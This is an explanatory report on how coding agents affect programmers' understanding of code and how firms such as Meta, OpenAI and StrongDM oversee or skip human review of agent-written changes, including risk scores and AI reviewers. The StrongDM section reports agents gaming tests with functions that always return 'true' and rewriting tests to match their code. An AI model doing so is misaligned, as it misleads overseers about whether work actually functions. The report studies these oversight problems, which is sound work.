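Comparing students whose first games were equally accurate removes the 17.7 points. The other two terms total about −14, so the agent users' small lead becomes a deficit.

The reversal is weaker evidence than the comprehension scores because it compares students who may differ in skill. A chatbot user who finished the game had to write most of it and was probably a good programmer, while agent users scored highly on the first task whatever their skill. The researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but the quiz's 12 multiple-choice questions measure skill only roughly. The simple comparison of comprehension scores avoids this problem because students were assigned at random.

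### Habits, limits and a second experiment

Some ways of working with the agent were associated with lower comprehension. Sending a new request automatically accepted the previous edits, and six students sometimes did this without reviewing them. They averaged 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the seven who approved edits file by file, which was still below the chatbot users' average. Students who pasted the task's requirements into the agent averaged 65 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who translated them into technical instructions. These groups are small and overlap, and stronger programmers may have better habits, although the pattern remained after adjustment for quiz scores.

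The students were partly aware of what they had missed. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and students who gave themselves higher ratings tended to score higher. The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

The participants were students working for course credit on one small program, which had about 125 lines of game logic in the agent group. They had little reason to study a game they would soon throw away, unlike an engineer who has to repair a payment system. A newer agent might write clearer code than GPT-4.1, or so much more code that programmers understand it even less. A single session also cannot show whether people catch up as they keep working on a program.

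*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well 35 participants, including academics and professional developers, could find errors in code. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chat model, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants found 89 per cent of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80 per cent in the code they had produced with the model and 67 per cent in the unfamiliar code. They therefore learned something about code by producing it with a model, but less than by writing it alone.

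In the study by Oertel and colleagues, the model also cut average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, while the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. On tasks this small, each involving only one function, the time saved far exceeds the extra reading time, but it may not make up for the additional errors that people missed. All the participants interviewed said they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and several expected the difference to grow with the size of the task.

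### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between how well a team understands its code and how well it needs to understand that code to maintain it. The name echoes technical debt, an older term for shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. A team can have either without the other, for example when an agent writes tidy code that nobody on the team can explain.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term cognitive debt instead. Usage varies, but her paper *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) reserves the term for a team's loss of shared understanding over time. On this view, no single person has ever needed to understand a whole system, as long as the team collectively understands enough to change it safely. The team can fall short of that when the only engineer who knew the payment code leaves, or when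 an agent wrote that code and no engineer ever knew it. Firms also depend on engineers who know the code to inspect it, since most reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data already knew the code they were reviewing.

A team can lose this understanding without any test failing. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt*, describes "a silent loss of shared theory". But the people interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) often knew what they were giving up. All 20 build software-engineering agents, and 18 also use such agents daily. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" reading them. Another knew of "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt unable to stop and remove it. A third had kept adding to code that worked, and later found no way to start reorganising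 it.

Three quarters of these interviewees worked at large technology companies, and people who build agents may use them more heavily than other programmers. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of people by reviewing 76 sources, most of them articles by working engineers. The engineers describe avoiding parts of a system they no longer trust, and taking four hours to investigate problems they once fixed in ten minutes. Because the researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", they found people who were already worried about the problem. Their review therefore shows what form it takes, but not how many teams have it.

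The same articles propose many remedies, including smaller code changes, written reasons for each decision and "comprehension gates", which stop engineers from merging code until they can explain it. One engineer set up an agent to quiz its user before each commit. There is little evidence on whether these remedies work. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

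### Naur's theory and an agent that answers questions

The "theory" in Storey's phrase comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur, whose 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* argues that the most important part of a program is in its programmers' heads. Naur used "theory" to mean the ability to explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, say why each part is the way it is, and see how a new requirement would fit. He thought that code and documents could not fully pass this on. In one of his examples, a team set out to extend another team's compiler. They had its code, full documentation and access to the original team, yet proposed patches that would have ruined its design. The original team saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives.

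Naur's programmers acquired their theory of a program by working on it. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues point out in *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) that developers can now accept an agent's changes without working out how they fit into the program, which weakens that process.

People may not need Naur's theory if an agent can read a large codebase in minutes and answer questions about it on request, just as most programmers don't need to know how their compiler works. Neither experiment tested this, because both measured what people knew without help. Balepur and colleagues took the agent away before the extension task, and Oertel and colleagues allowed no outside help during the search for errors. An engineer at work can usually keep asking the agent questions.

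An agent's answer is only an assurance until the person has other evidence for it, and that evidence is easier to get for some questions than for others. Suppose the engineer at the online shop asks whether any order can still produce a negative total, and the agent says no. The engineer doesn't need to understand all of the code to try awkward combinations of discounts and gift cards, search past orders for negative totals, or ask for a formal proof.

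The agent's answer is harder to check when the engineer asks what else in the program uses the gift-card balance. If the agent lists four places, the engineer can open each one and confirm that it belongs on the list. But the engineer has to search separately for any places the agent missed, and that search may not find code that accesses the balance indirectly.

The code may not show why the shop allows gift cards and discounts on the same order. Perhaps a manager promised it to a large customer. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a developer can ask the colleague who made such a decision, but "the model has no way to ask". An agent could also give a plausible but false reason, a danger that the engineers in Tavantzis and colleagues' review mention. A programmer can reliably check the reason only by finding a record of the decision or a person who remembers it. Agents add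 to this problem when they make design decisions themselves, because their reasons are lost when the session ends unless something saves them.

Asking the agent for tests raises the same problem that Catalini and colleagues raised about AI checking AI. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that tests are no longer independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. The person must then check whether the tests express what they wanted, as well as whether the code passes them.

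One interviewee's team lets the agent diagnose and repair bugs in code that people cannot follow, then reruns the old tests. Lyu and colleagues asked 80 other builders of agents about 12 practices, and this one had the least support, with 54 per cent calling it effective. A larger share, 67 per cent, endorsed the more radical plan of keeping the specifications and tests and having an agent rewrite the program whenever it needs to change. People would then have less code to understand, but someone would still need to know whether the specifications covered everything that mattered.

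A person with a capable agent can therefore manage with much less of the theory than Naur's programmers needed, especially for questions that a quick experiment can settle. They still need enough to think of the right question and recognise an implausible answer. A study could measure how much is enough by letting programmers use the agent, planting some false answers among its replies and recording who notices.

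### Interfaces that show how a program fits together

Chou and colleagues built Vibe-GUIDE to preserve some of this knowledge while an agent works. It shows a map of the program, with at most eight boxes, beside the usual chat. Each box stands for something the program does, such as detecting duplicate payments, and labelled arrows show how the parts affect one another. A box blinks while the agent works on the matching files and stays highlighted after the agent changes them. The user can click a box to see more detail or request a change.

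The researchers randomly assigned eight people to the full system and eight to the same system without the map. All 16 used an agent to add features to an existing program that converts plain text into web pages. They worked through three 15-minute tasks, each building on the one before. They then took a comprehension test, during which they could look at the program but not ask the agent anything.

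| Median result | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had added (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact locations in the code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra minutes on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The map made almost no difference to the main score, shown in the first row. People who had it seemed to learn more about how the parts fitted together and less about where the code was. That would be a good trade, since a search can find code but may not show how it relates to other parts. With eight people in each group, though, both differences could be due to chance. The difference in pace is clearer. People without the map slowed down as the program grew, while those with it did not, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and say it needs repeating.

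Neither group understood much about the features they had just added. The median participant earned little more than a third of the points, with the program still open in front of them. All eight map users said they accepted some changes without really checking them. The researchers partly blame their own tasks, which came with ready-made tests and instructions that participants could paste straight into the agent. Another AI model draws the map, so a wrong arrow could mislead the user. Participants still wanted line-by-line comparisons and independent tests before trusting a change.

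Wang and colleagues propose that agents choose evidence to suit the task and the person. For a web page, the agent would show the page itself. For a program that cleans data, it might briefly describe each step, including how it handled missing values. A list of changed lines is a poor way to judge a layout, and people without programming experience may be unable to read it. But an agent that misunderstands the task may also choose the wrong thing to show.

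They also suggest measuring how often a person's verdict on an agent's work matches the truth, which could test such proposals. If reviewers see 50 correct changes and 50 faulty ones, approve 45 of the correct ones and reject 30 of the faulty ones, they are right 75 per cent of the time. A new way of presenting the evidence would increase inspection capacity if it raised that figure without taking more time. However, if 90 per cent of changes were correct, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 90 per cent of the time, so a fair test should count missed faults separately.

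Tudor Gîrba, a software engineer who leads work on a programming environment called Glamorous Toolkit, advocates moldable development, in which engineers build a small custom tool for each question about a system instead of reading through the code. To find out what happens to gift cards, the shop's engineer might build a view that lists every payment into and out of each card and marks any card whose balance does not match those payments. The view uses the system's actual records, so a marked card is direct evidence of a fault.

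Agents could greatly reduce this work, because they can write such a tool in minutes. The engineer would still have to check the tool, but 30 lines are far easier to read than the system it examines, and the engineer can try it on a card whose history they know. They can also run it again after every change, though they can use it to answer only the question they built it for.

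## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code changes

Better tools can help engineers understand code, but they do not reduce the number of changes waiting for approval. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried to reduce the number that people need to read. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves changes it rates as low-risk and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind, as reviewers were at other firms that adopted coding agents. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of significant lines in each change a person added to the main code rose by 105.9 per cent within a year. Changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, and the researchers attribute more than 80 per cent of that increase to coding agents. If the two figures describe the same changes,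 each developer was producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although the paper does not give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

### From submission to landing

RACER, an agent at Meta, does routine jobs such as removing dead code, for example functions that no other part of a program seems to use. It was landing about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study. It works from runbooks, prepared prompts that each describe one type of job.

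RADAR first identifies who or what made the change, then checks whether the runbook is eligible. The runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. It also needs a minimum number of landed changes, with few rejected by reviewers or later undone. A blocklist permanently excludes certain runbooks that have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes to keep it from flooding the system.

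RADAR then checks the change itself against fixed rules. It sends the change to a person if, for example, the change affects open-source code or code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

A machine-learned model, the Diff Risk Score, then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. RADAR uses the score as a percentile, so the safest half of changes qualify at a threshold of 50, and only the safest 5% qualify at a threshold of 5.

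If the score is low enough, an AI reviewer reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as deleting dead code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as logic errors and security holes. It approves the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and it rates its own confidence as at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer is right when it is that confident.

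Deterministic checks, such as automated tests, must also pass. The change then lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

The requirements depend on the source of the change:

| Source | Default risk-score threshold | AI review of each change | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that applies a fixed rule | none | no | People approve the rule in advance |
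| An AI model making bulk edits | safest 20% | yes | People review its set-up |
| RACER | safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks with strong records | yes | A 60-day record and a daily cap |
| A person | safest 5% | yes | A suitable role or experience, and a place on an on-call rota |

RADAR has two levels of approval for changes by people. At the first, the author can land the change immediately and a colleague reviews it later. At the second, which has stricter criteria, the change needs no human review. An engineer who used an agent to fix the shop's gift-card fault would probably count as a human author, since Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people use AI in changes they submit themselves.

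Each organisation within Meta can adjust these thresholds. One has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer. That removes a safeguard against errors that RACER and the AI reviewer might share, since both use language models.

Inspecting a fixed-rule program can justify trusting the many edits it makes. Someone who has checked a rule for renaming a function, for example, does not need to read all 5,000 edits it produces. But an AI model's edits may differ each time, so RADAR checks them individually.

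### What the risk score can and cannot tell

Meta originally developed the score to relax its code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it stopped most changes to avoid outages. During one event in 2024, the score let engineers land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, according to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025).

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained the model on past changes, labelled by whether each had caused a severe incident. The labels are unusually reliable because experts at Meta trace each severe incident to its cause. The model uses a change's title, test plan and edited code to estimate the probability that it will cause a severe incident, and this probability is the change's risk score.

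Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent of changes then still contain 40 per cent of the harmful ones. Dividing each group's share of harmful changes by its share of all changes gives its risk relative to the average:

flagged changes: 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

other changes: 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

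Suppose 200 of 100,000 changes cause incidents, with 120 of them among the 10,000 flagged changes and 80 among the other 90,000. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as risky as an unflagged one, but almost 99 per cent of flagged changes are harmless. The score is useful for deciding where reviewers should look first, but it is weaker evidence that any particular unflagged change is safe.

Abreu and colleagues tested their models on 181,052 code changes from 2023, of which 305 (0.17 per cent) caused severe incidents. The best model caught 42.3 per cent of these harmful changes when it flagged a tenth of all changes, and 88.5 per cent when it flagged half. The unflagged half, which corresponds to RADAR's loosest threshold, therefore contained 11.5 per cent of the harmful changes. A change in that half was about 23 per cent as likely as the average change to cause a severe incident.

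Those results may not hold for code written by newer agents, and Abreu and colleagues warn that the model may need regular retraining. A percentile also shows only how risky a change is relative to others, so if Meta keeps recalculating the percentiles and all its code becomes riskier, the safest half will still qualify.

The same threshold could also be much less safe at another company. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a risk score at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5 per cent of changes to the live service led to reported incidents. If that score sorted changes as well as Meta's does, about 1.2 per cent of the changes in the safest half would still cause incidents, roughly 30 times the rate for Meta's safest half. Part of the difference may come from what each company counts as an incident.

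The 60-day record that RADAR requires adds limited evidence about each runbook's safety. If a runbook has landed 1,000 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is above the 0.17 per cent average in Abreu and colleagues' data. The requirement can screen out bad runbooks, but showing that one is exceptionally safe would take many more changes.

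### Safe changes or good review

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, and it had reached 25,000 reviews a day. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed at one third the rate of other changes, and those it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of others.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios do not show that automatic review works better than human review. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the safer half of changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half. That was before RADAR existed, when Meta's engineers routinely reviewed one another's changes. RADAR's other filters probably widen the gap, since they exclude sensitive code and favour edits to comments or formatting, which are very unlikely to cause an outage. The incident ratio could look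 just as good even if the AI reviewer were somewhat worse than a person at finding faults.

The revert rate is probably a better guide than the incident rate to how often RADAR approves changes it shouldn't. It fell much less than the incident rate, perhaps because mistakes in routine changes are fairly common but seldom disrupt a service. But engineers revert some changes only as a precaution, and they may fix a fault without reverting the change. Both rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land, so the incident rate per landed change could be up to 1.6 times as high.

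A footnote comes closer to comparing RADAR with human reviewers. Experts examined all the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a human reviewer would not have caught the faults either. If so, skipping human review did little harm in these cases. But Adams and colleagues do not give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided, and it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

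Meta could test this directly by randomly assigning eligible changes to RADAR or to a person. The trial would need to be large, since the safest half of changes in Abreu and colleagues' data caused only about 39 incidents per 100,000. RADAR handles enough changes to supply such a trial within weeks, but people would have to review tens of thousands of changes that RADAR now handles for them.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 per cent. Meta gave about half of them an additional expert reviewer. Authors who tried to land one of these changes without an expert's approval also saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason. In the group with the additional reviewer, authors abandoned 13 per cent more changes than in the other group, and 9.56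 per cent more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to landing was only 0.45 per cent longer.

Random assignment makes it likely that the extra reviewer and the warning caused these differences, but Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure whether incidents fell. An author who edits a change until its score drops may have made it safer, or may only have removed something the model associates with danger.

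### How much time RADAR saves

Adams and colleagues write that RADAR cut the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a duration cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. Houck takes the figure to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70 per cent. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330 per cent longer than those RADAR handled, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77 per cent.

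The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35 per cent lower. The medians of separate stages don't sum to the overall median, but this suggests that much of the saving came outside review. For example, RACER's changes can land without waiting for an author to return to them. RADAR also handles simpler changes, which people would probably have closed faster even without it.

Adams and colleagues describe their analysis as a difference-in-differences comparison, but they report only the gap between changes reviewed by RADAR and changes reviewed by people, with no figures from before RADAR was introduced. They acknowledge that they do not provide the full model and that the changes were not randomly assigned.

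Meta loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent, after which RADAR approved 60.31 per cent of eligible changes. The paper does not give the earlier approval rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety remained stable, but their revert and incident rates combine all 535,000 changes. The rates therefore cannot show whether the newly eligible changes, which their own score ranks as riskier, were reverted or caused incidents more often.

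The paper lists several other reasons for caution. Meta was changing its eligibility rules and AI models during the same period. RADAR may also have given people more time for the remaining changes, which would affect the comparison group. Meta has one large shared codebase, extensive automated tests and a system for releasing changes gradually, so a company without these might get worse results.

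RADAR can clearly handle many routine changes, and nothing in the published results suggests that it has caused many incidents. It is still unknown how many more or fewer faults human reviewers would have let through.

### Grading oversight by possible harm

RADAR relies heavily on how likely a change is to cause an incident, and uses fixed exclusions for some code where mistakes would be especially serious. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes that banks and other regulated firms start from the possible harm. Kang classifies each task by four things: whether regulators require human oversight of the function involved, how directly the code affects customers, whether the firm can undo the change, and how sensitive the data is. The result determines how closely people supervise the agent:

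| Tier | Example at a fictional bank | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the threshold for approving loans | A person approves the plan before the agent writes code, then approves its release |
| 2 | Change the transfer screen in a mobile app | A person approves the release |
| 3 | Add a field to an internal log | People step in only if monitoring finds a problem |

The loan example shows why likelihood alone is not enough. Changing the threshold may mean editing a single number, which a model trained on outages might rate as very safe. But the wrong number could lead the bank to reject thousands of good applicants without causing an outage.

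Kang includes two safeguards against putting a task in too low a tier. Tasks that the system cannot classify confidently should go to tier 1, as should code one step away from a regulated function. However, the published rules assign code that directly affects customers to tier 2, unless it is itself regulated, before applying either safeguard. An unregulated internal tool that connects directly to loan approval would therefore get tier 1, while an unregulated customer-facing screen with the same connection would get tier 2. This contradicts Kang's claim that a higher risk never leads to a lower tier, although reordering the rules would fix the problem. Kang acknowledges that the system can also fail when it is confident in wrong information about a task.

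A type of task can move to a less supervised tier after at least 20 consecutive clean releases, if the firm's compliance staff agree. Twenty is a small number, because even if one release in seven were faulty, 20 in a row would all be clean almost 5 per cent of the time.

Kang estimates that firms would keep about 91 per cent of the speed of unsupervised agents. Kang assumes that 70 per cent of tasks fall into tier 3 and keep 98 per cent of their speed, 20 per cent are in tier 2 and keep 85 per cent, and 10 per cent are in tier 1 and keep 55 per cent. Other assumptions give results from 84 to 97 per cent. Kang has no data from firms using the system, so these figures show only what would follow from the assumptions. A bank whose code is mostly customer-facing would save much less time.

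### When small changes combine

Approving each low-risk change separately may still leave a system with a large overall risk, most simply because there are so many changes. If one approved change in 10,000 causes an incident and 15,000 land each day, the firm can expect three incidents every two days. Making each change safer will not reduce that total if the number of changes grows faster than the risk per change falls.

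Faults can also spread between changes. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives an invented example in which one agent accidentally leaves out the last day of a billing period. A second agent is writing a function that calculates the period's length. The function's test fails once the agent incorporates the first change, so the agent makes the function leave out the last day too. Reverting the first change no longer solves the problem, because the second function still counts 30 days in March.

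Russo models this process like an epidemic. Two changes are linked if they are open at the same time and edit the same file. Let q be the probability that a fault crosses a link, and κ the average number of further links it finds after reaching a new change. Each affected change then passes the fault to R others on average:

R = q × κ

In a simple version of the model, a single fault ends up in two changes on average when R is 0.5, and in ten when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the fault can keep spreading, so the critical value of q is 1/κ. If κ is 20, for example, the fault can keep spreading once it crosses more than 5 per cent of links.

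κ is much larger than the average number of links per change because a fault is more likely to reach changes with many links. If k is the number of links a change has, κ = (average of k² − average of k) / average of k. Across 33,105 changes by coding agents in 2,731 public code repositories, the average change had about 2.6 links but κ was about 108. Russo also calculated the critical value for each repository. It was below 5 per cent in only 13 repositories, but those contained 42.5 per cent of all the changes.

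Nobody knows how close real projects are to these critical values, because Russo has not been able to measure q. A pilot that replayed pairs of past changes with a planted fault produced no usable measurements. Many links probably carry little risk. In the repository with the lowest critical value, 96 per cent of links ran through documentation and files that control automated checks. Russo also assumes that links form at random, and counts them over seven months regardless of the order in which changes landed.

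Human reviewers could miss such a fault as easily as RADAR, since they also usually examine one change at a time. Russo suggests showing reviewers which other open changes affect the same files. A system like RADAR could use the same information, for instance by sending a change to a person when many others affect the same file. Abreu and colleagues do not list other open changes among the inputs to the risk score.

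A change can also weaken a program's design without causing a fault. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes a web application whose rules require all database requests to go through one part of the code. An agent speeds up the product catalogue by querying the database directly. The change works and passes its tests, but the program can now reach the database without going through the controls in that part. Twenty such shortcuts would make it hard to change the database safely. The paper has no measurements of how often this happens. It proposes writing such design rules in a form that a computer can check against the agent's plans and actions.

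Houck applies a similar argument to people. Each decision to skip review may be reasonable, but together these decisions can remove one of the main ways a team learns about its own code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but say their analysis of knowledge sharing currently favours RADAR, because the changes it handles differ from those people usually review. They do not publish that analysis, and they warn that this may change as RADAR approves more of Meta's code.

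## Two products built without required human code review

At Meta, an AI reviewer is one of several checks, and people still read the changes that RADAR rates as riskier. Two smaller teams dropped the requirement for human review. At OpenAI, engineers working on an internal product could still review code if they chose to. A three-person team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to sensitive systems, banned human code review.

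### A million lines in five months

The OpenAI team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that nobody would write code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that after five months the product had about a million lines, added through roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, some daily.

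At 200 lines an hour, a rate between Fagan's and Cisco's, one person would need 5,000 hours to read a million lines. Three engineers working 40-hour weeks have about 2,600 hours in five months, so a single reading would have taken almost twice their working time. Reviewing every change would have taken longer, because agents also wrote code that they later replaced. However, the million lines include documentation and internal tools, which may need less careful reading.

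The team estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken about ten times as long. The table uses that estimate as given and assumes three engineers throughout.

| Way of working | Hours spent building | Hours for one reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code and read it | 26,000 | 5,000 | 31,000 |
| Agents write the code and people read it | 2,600 | 5,000 | 7,600 |
| Agents write the code and nobody reads it | 2,600 | 0 | 2,600 |

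On these figures, a larger team at OpenAI could have read every line of the code and still used only a quarter of the labour needed to write and read it by hand. But reading would have grown from a sixth of the work to two thirds, and the product would have taken almost three times as much labour as it did. Any extra readers would also have had to learn the code first.

### What the team used instead of reading

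Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. It often merges the change itself. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of delaying the merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. That is reasonable for a misplaced button, which a user will report and an agent can quickly fix, but less reasonable for a leak of personal data, which no later correction can undo.

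With less code to read, the team found that its bottleneck was "human QA capacity", the time people had to try out the product and check that it worked, so the engineers had Codex do much of the testing. Each change gets its own running copy of the application, which the agent operates through a browser. To fix a bug, the agent reproduces it and records a video of the failure, then changes the code and records a second video of the same steps. Watching two short videos is much faster than reading the average pull request, which added about 670 lines, but the videos show only the steps the agent chose to try.

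Each copy also produces its own telemetry, which the agent can search. An engineer can ask the agent to make a service start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent can measure the startup time, edit the code and measure again. Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

To protect the program's design, the team divided each part of the product into fixed layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and allowed dependencies between them in only one direction. Linters, programs that check code without running it, reject any change that breaks this rule and print instructions for fixing it. A similar rule would stop an agent from bypassing the proper route to a database, as in the product catalogue example. Someone has to understand the rule once, and a computer can then apply it to every change. But Codex also wrote the linters, and if one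 silently stopped working, the team could mistake the lack of reported violations for evidence that the code follows the rule.

Codex tends to copy patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up and could not keep pace. They then wrote down their preferences as rules. Background agents now search for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code. The repository also holds plans and decision logs, which preserve some of the reasoning that would otherwise be lost when an agent's session ends.

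In *Harness Engineering*, Birgitta Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, writes that all these measures protect the code's internal quality, but that the account lacks "verification of functionality and behaviour". This is slightly too harsh, since the browser tests do check behaviour, and people still set the acceptance criteria and judge the results. But Lopopolo gives no figures for bugs, outages or faulty changes, so readers cannot tell how well the checks work. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

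The product's users were also mostly OpenAI's own staff, who could report problems directly to the team. Five months is too short to show whether the design will stay coherent, and Lopopolo says the team does not know how it will develop over years.

### Hidden scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM's team began in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the founders had noticed newer models tended to build on correct work during long tasks, whereas earlier ones had accumulated errors until the program collapsed. The team adopted two rules, that people must not write the code and must not review it.

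Its agents soon found shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test without doing any work. For example, an access check like this would pass every test where an authorised employee logs in, but it would also let in everyone else. More tests did not fully solve the problem, because an agent that can edit the codebase can also rewrite the tests to match its code.

The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the codebase. For the online shop, a scenario might describe a customer who pays for a €20 order with a €25 gift card and comes back a week later to spend the remaining €5. The agent's flawed edit would fail this scenario because it wipes out the balance, even if nobody had thought to write a test for card balances.

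Machine-learning researchers similarly keep a "holdout" set of data out of a model's training and use it to test the model afterwards. The protection weakens if the agents keep revising their code in response to the scenario results, because they can gradually fit the code to scenarios they have never seen. A team can guard against this by reserving some scenarios for a final check.

An AI model judges whether each run of a scenario went well. Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. McCarthy's team runs the scenarios repeatedly and calculates what it calls satisfaction:

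satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs

Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and 970 of the 1,000 runs go well. Satisfaction is 97 per cent. The 30 failures might be scattered, or 20 of them might come from one scenario that fails every time, such as a dismissed employee who keeps their access. The average is the same in both cases, though the difference matters a great deal for security software.

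The score also depends on the judge. Let s be the true share of satisfactory runs and m the share of unsatisfactory runs that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge never rejects a good run, then:

reported satisfaction = s + m × (1 − s)

If s is 90 per cent and m is 40 per cent, the reported score is 94 per cent. With 1,000 independent runs, chance could move that score by about 1.5 percentage points either way. With 100,000 runs, chance could move it by only 0.15 points, but the score would still be near 94 per cent because more runs don't correct the judge's mistakes.

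Running so many scenarios against real services would be slow and expensive, so the team built working copies of six outside products, including Slack and the login service Okta. With these copies, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services.

*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agents built copies of real services. The team gave the agents a service's public documentation and had them write a program that imitated the service. The copy also had to work with the software libraries that other programmers already use to connect to the real service. This check provides some independent evidence that the copy is accurate, because StrongDM's agents did not write those libraries. It may still miss differences in timing. If the real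 service took a minute to cut off a dismissed employee and the copy did it immediately, every scenario could pass even though the employee would keep access to the real service for that minute.

Willison, a software developer who visited the team in October 2025, saw simulated employees in the copy of Slack asking for access to systems. Willison was surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed AI-written code, and had doubts about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, or about $20,000 a month. At an assumed $100 an hour, the same money would buy 200 hours of human review, enough to read 40,000 lines, compared with the roughly 67,000 lines that each of OpenAI's three engineers produced per month. The AI spending covers writing the code as well as checking it, but at this level, agents are not obviously much cheaper than human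 reviewers.

The security company Delinea agreed on 15 January to buy StrongDM (Delinea, 2026), three weeks before McCarthy described the factory in public. It completed the purchase on 5 March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). In September it joined Project Glasswing, in which organisations use the AI company Anthropic's models to look for security flaws. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* that Delinea is using Claude Mythos 5.1 to examine its own code for storing and managing passwords and other credentials. These sources don't show whether StrongDM's team kept its rule after the sale or how its software has performed.

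### Circular checks and unclear liability

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's method is circular, because the same kind of AI writes the code and decides whether it works. Catalini and colleagues raised the same concern about AI checking AI.

StrongDM's method is less circular than this suggests. According to the essay, no human wrote the tests, but engineers designed the scenarios, which brings in human ideas about what could go wrong. The outside libraries provide another check on the copied services. The objection applies most clearly to the AI judge, which decides whether a run would have satisfied a user. The team could measure how much this matters by having people judge a random sample of runs and comparing their verdicts with the AI judge's.

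The essay's other objections are legal. If an access system fails because of an error no person saw, it is unclear whether the blame lies with the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product. A customer who asks how the vendor built the software may get an honest answer and still be unable to judge it, because no industry standard defines an adequate satisfaction score.

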